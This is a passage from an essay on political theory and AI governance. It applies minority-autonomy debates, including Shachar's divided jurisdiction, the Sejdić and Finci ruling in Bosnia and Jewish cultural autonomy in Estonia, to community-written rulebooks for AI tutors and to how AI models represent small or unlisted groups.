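A right to leave doesn't answer Okin's objection, because a ten-year-old can't use that right. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposed a more useful answer in her 2001 book *Multicultural Jurisdictions*. She would divide authority within a single subject, so that neither the group nor the state controls all of it. In a divorce, for example, religious authorities might decide whether the marriage has ended under religious law, while the state divides the property. Members could turn to the other authority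 if the first failed them, which would give each authority a reason to treat them well.

The tutor's core already follows this pattern, since the council explains what marriage means and the state explains the law. But the core helps only children who ask, and a girl who has never heard that she may refuse a marriage won't ask about it, so the tutor should tell every pupil a few such facts at a set age. The council would probably object, but these facts protect children when the danger comes from their parents and leaders. The tutor should also not share a child's questions with the council or, where she might be at risk, with her parents.

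### People who fit no list

Any system that shares power among named groups has to decide how to treat people who belong to none of them. The peace agreement that ended Bosnia's war in 1995 reserved the three-member presidency and the upper house of parliament, the House of Peoples, for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish, so neither could stand for these offices. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Sejdic and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the rule also excluded the country's other national minorities, 14 in all.

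The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) that this was unlawful discrimination. Bosnia still hadn't removed the ethnic requirements by its 2022 elections. Another citizen, Slaven Kovačević, then complained that the requirements kept him from voting for his preferred candidates. He won in 2023, but in June 2025 the court's Grand Chamber declared his case inadmissible. Verfassungsblog's *A Fallen Curtain and Open Questions* (2025) warns that the decision could make strict ethnic quotas harder to challenge.

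AI researchers can leave people out in the same way. Zhao and colleagues needed groups large enough for the most common answer to be stable, so they dropped political independents who leaned towards neither party and people outside the survey's two gender categories. They acknowledge that their 13 groups leave out people who fit none of them, and that a model representing a group gives its most common view rather than the range of views within it.

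A state should therefore keep its default tutor good enough that nobody needs to belong to a group to get a decent one. It should let any association that meets published conditions write a rulebook, rather than keep a fixed list of recognised peoples. If it reserves seats on a standards body, it should leave some open to candidates who belong to no group, and eligibility for any seat with general power should not depend on a candidate's identity.

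### Too few to run a council

Bauböck points out that Renner's plan offered least to the most scattered peoples, such as Roma and Jews, who weren't a majority in any district. Bauer openly opposed autonomy for Jews, whom he expected to assimilate. Yet Estonia's Jews, one of the smallest groups anywhere to gain autonomy, made good use of it. Weiss-Wendt, in *Thanks to the Germans!*, calls them unintended beneficiaries of a concession to the Germans, whose land the government had taken. The Jews had no members of parliament and, according to the Estonian Jewish Museum's *The Declaration of the Cultural Autonomy of the Jewish National Minority*, put their proposals forward through German members. So a small group can gain a lot from a general right that a stronger group has won.

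Money and organisation matter as well as numbers. Estonia's Russians were nearly five times as numerous as its Germans but never set up a council, partly because they were divided and many were poor. The Swedes never set one up either. Russians and Swedes already had public schools in their own languages, so they also had less to gain from a council.

A rulebook for an AI tutor costs far less than a school. Fifty families could write one over a few months by adapting another community's text and sharing the cost of testing. They wouldn't need to live near one another. For *Mod-Guide* (2026), a system that gives feedback on insensitive speech, researchers in Bangladesh collected material from 11 Hindu and 11 Chakma participants through online groups. Eleven participants can't represent a whole community, but they can point out insults that outsiders miss. The fifty families would still have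 trouble checking a developer's work, and a model would probably predict their views less accurately than those of a large church.

Autonomy helps only groups that want something for themselves. People who think AI systems might have feelings could commission a chatbot that discusses the possibility openly, but they mainly object that everyone else's chatbot has to deny it. Voters who want no chatbot to advise anyone on abortion are in the same position. The religious parents would get their tutor but, like the other two groups, would still lose votes on the rules that everyone shares.
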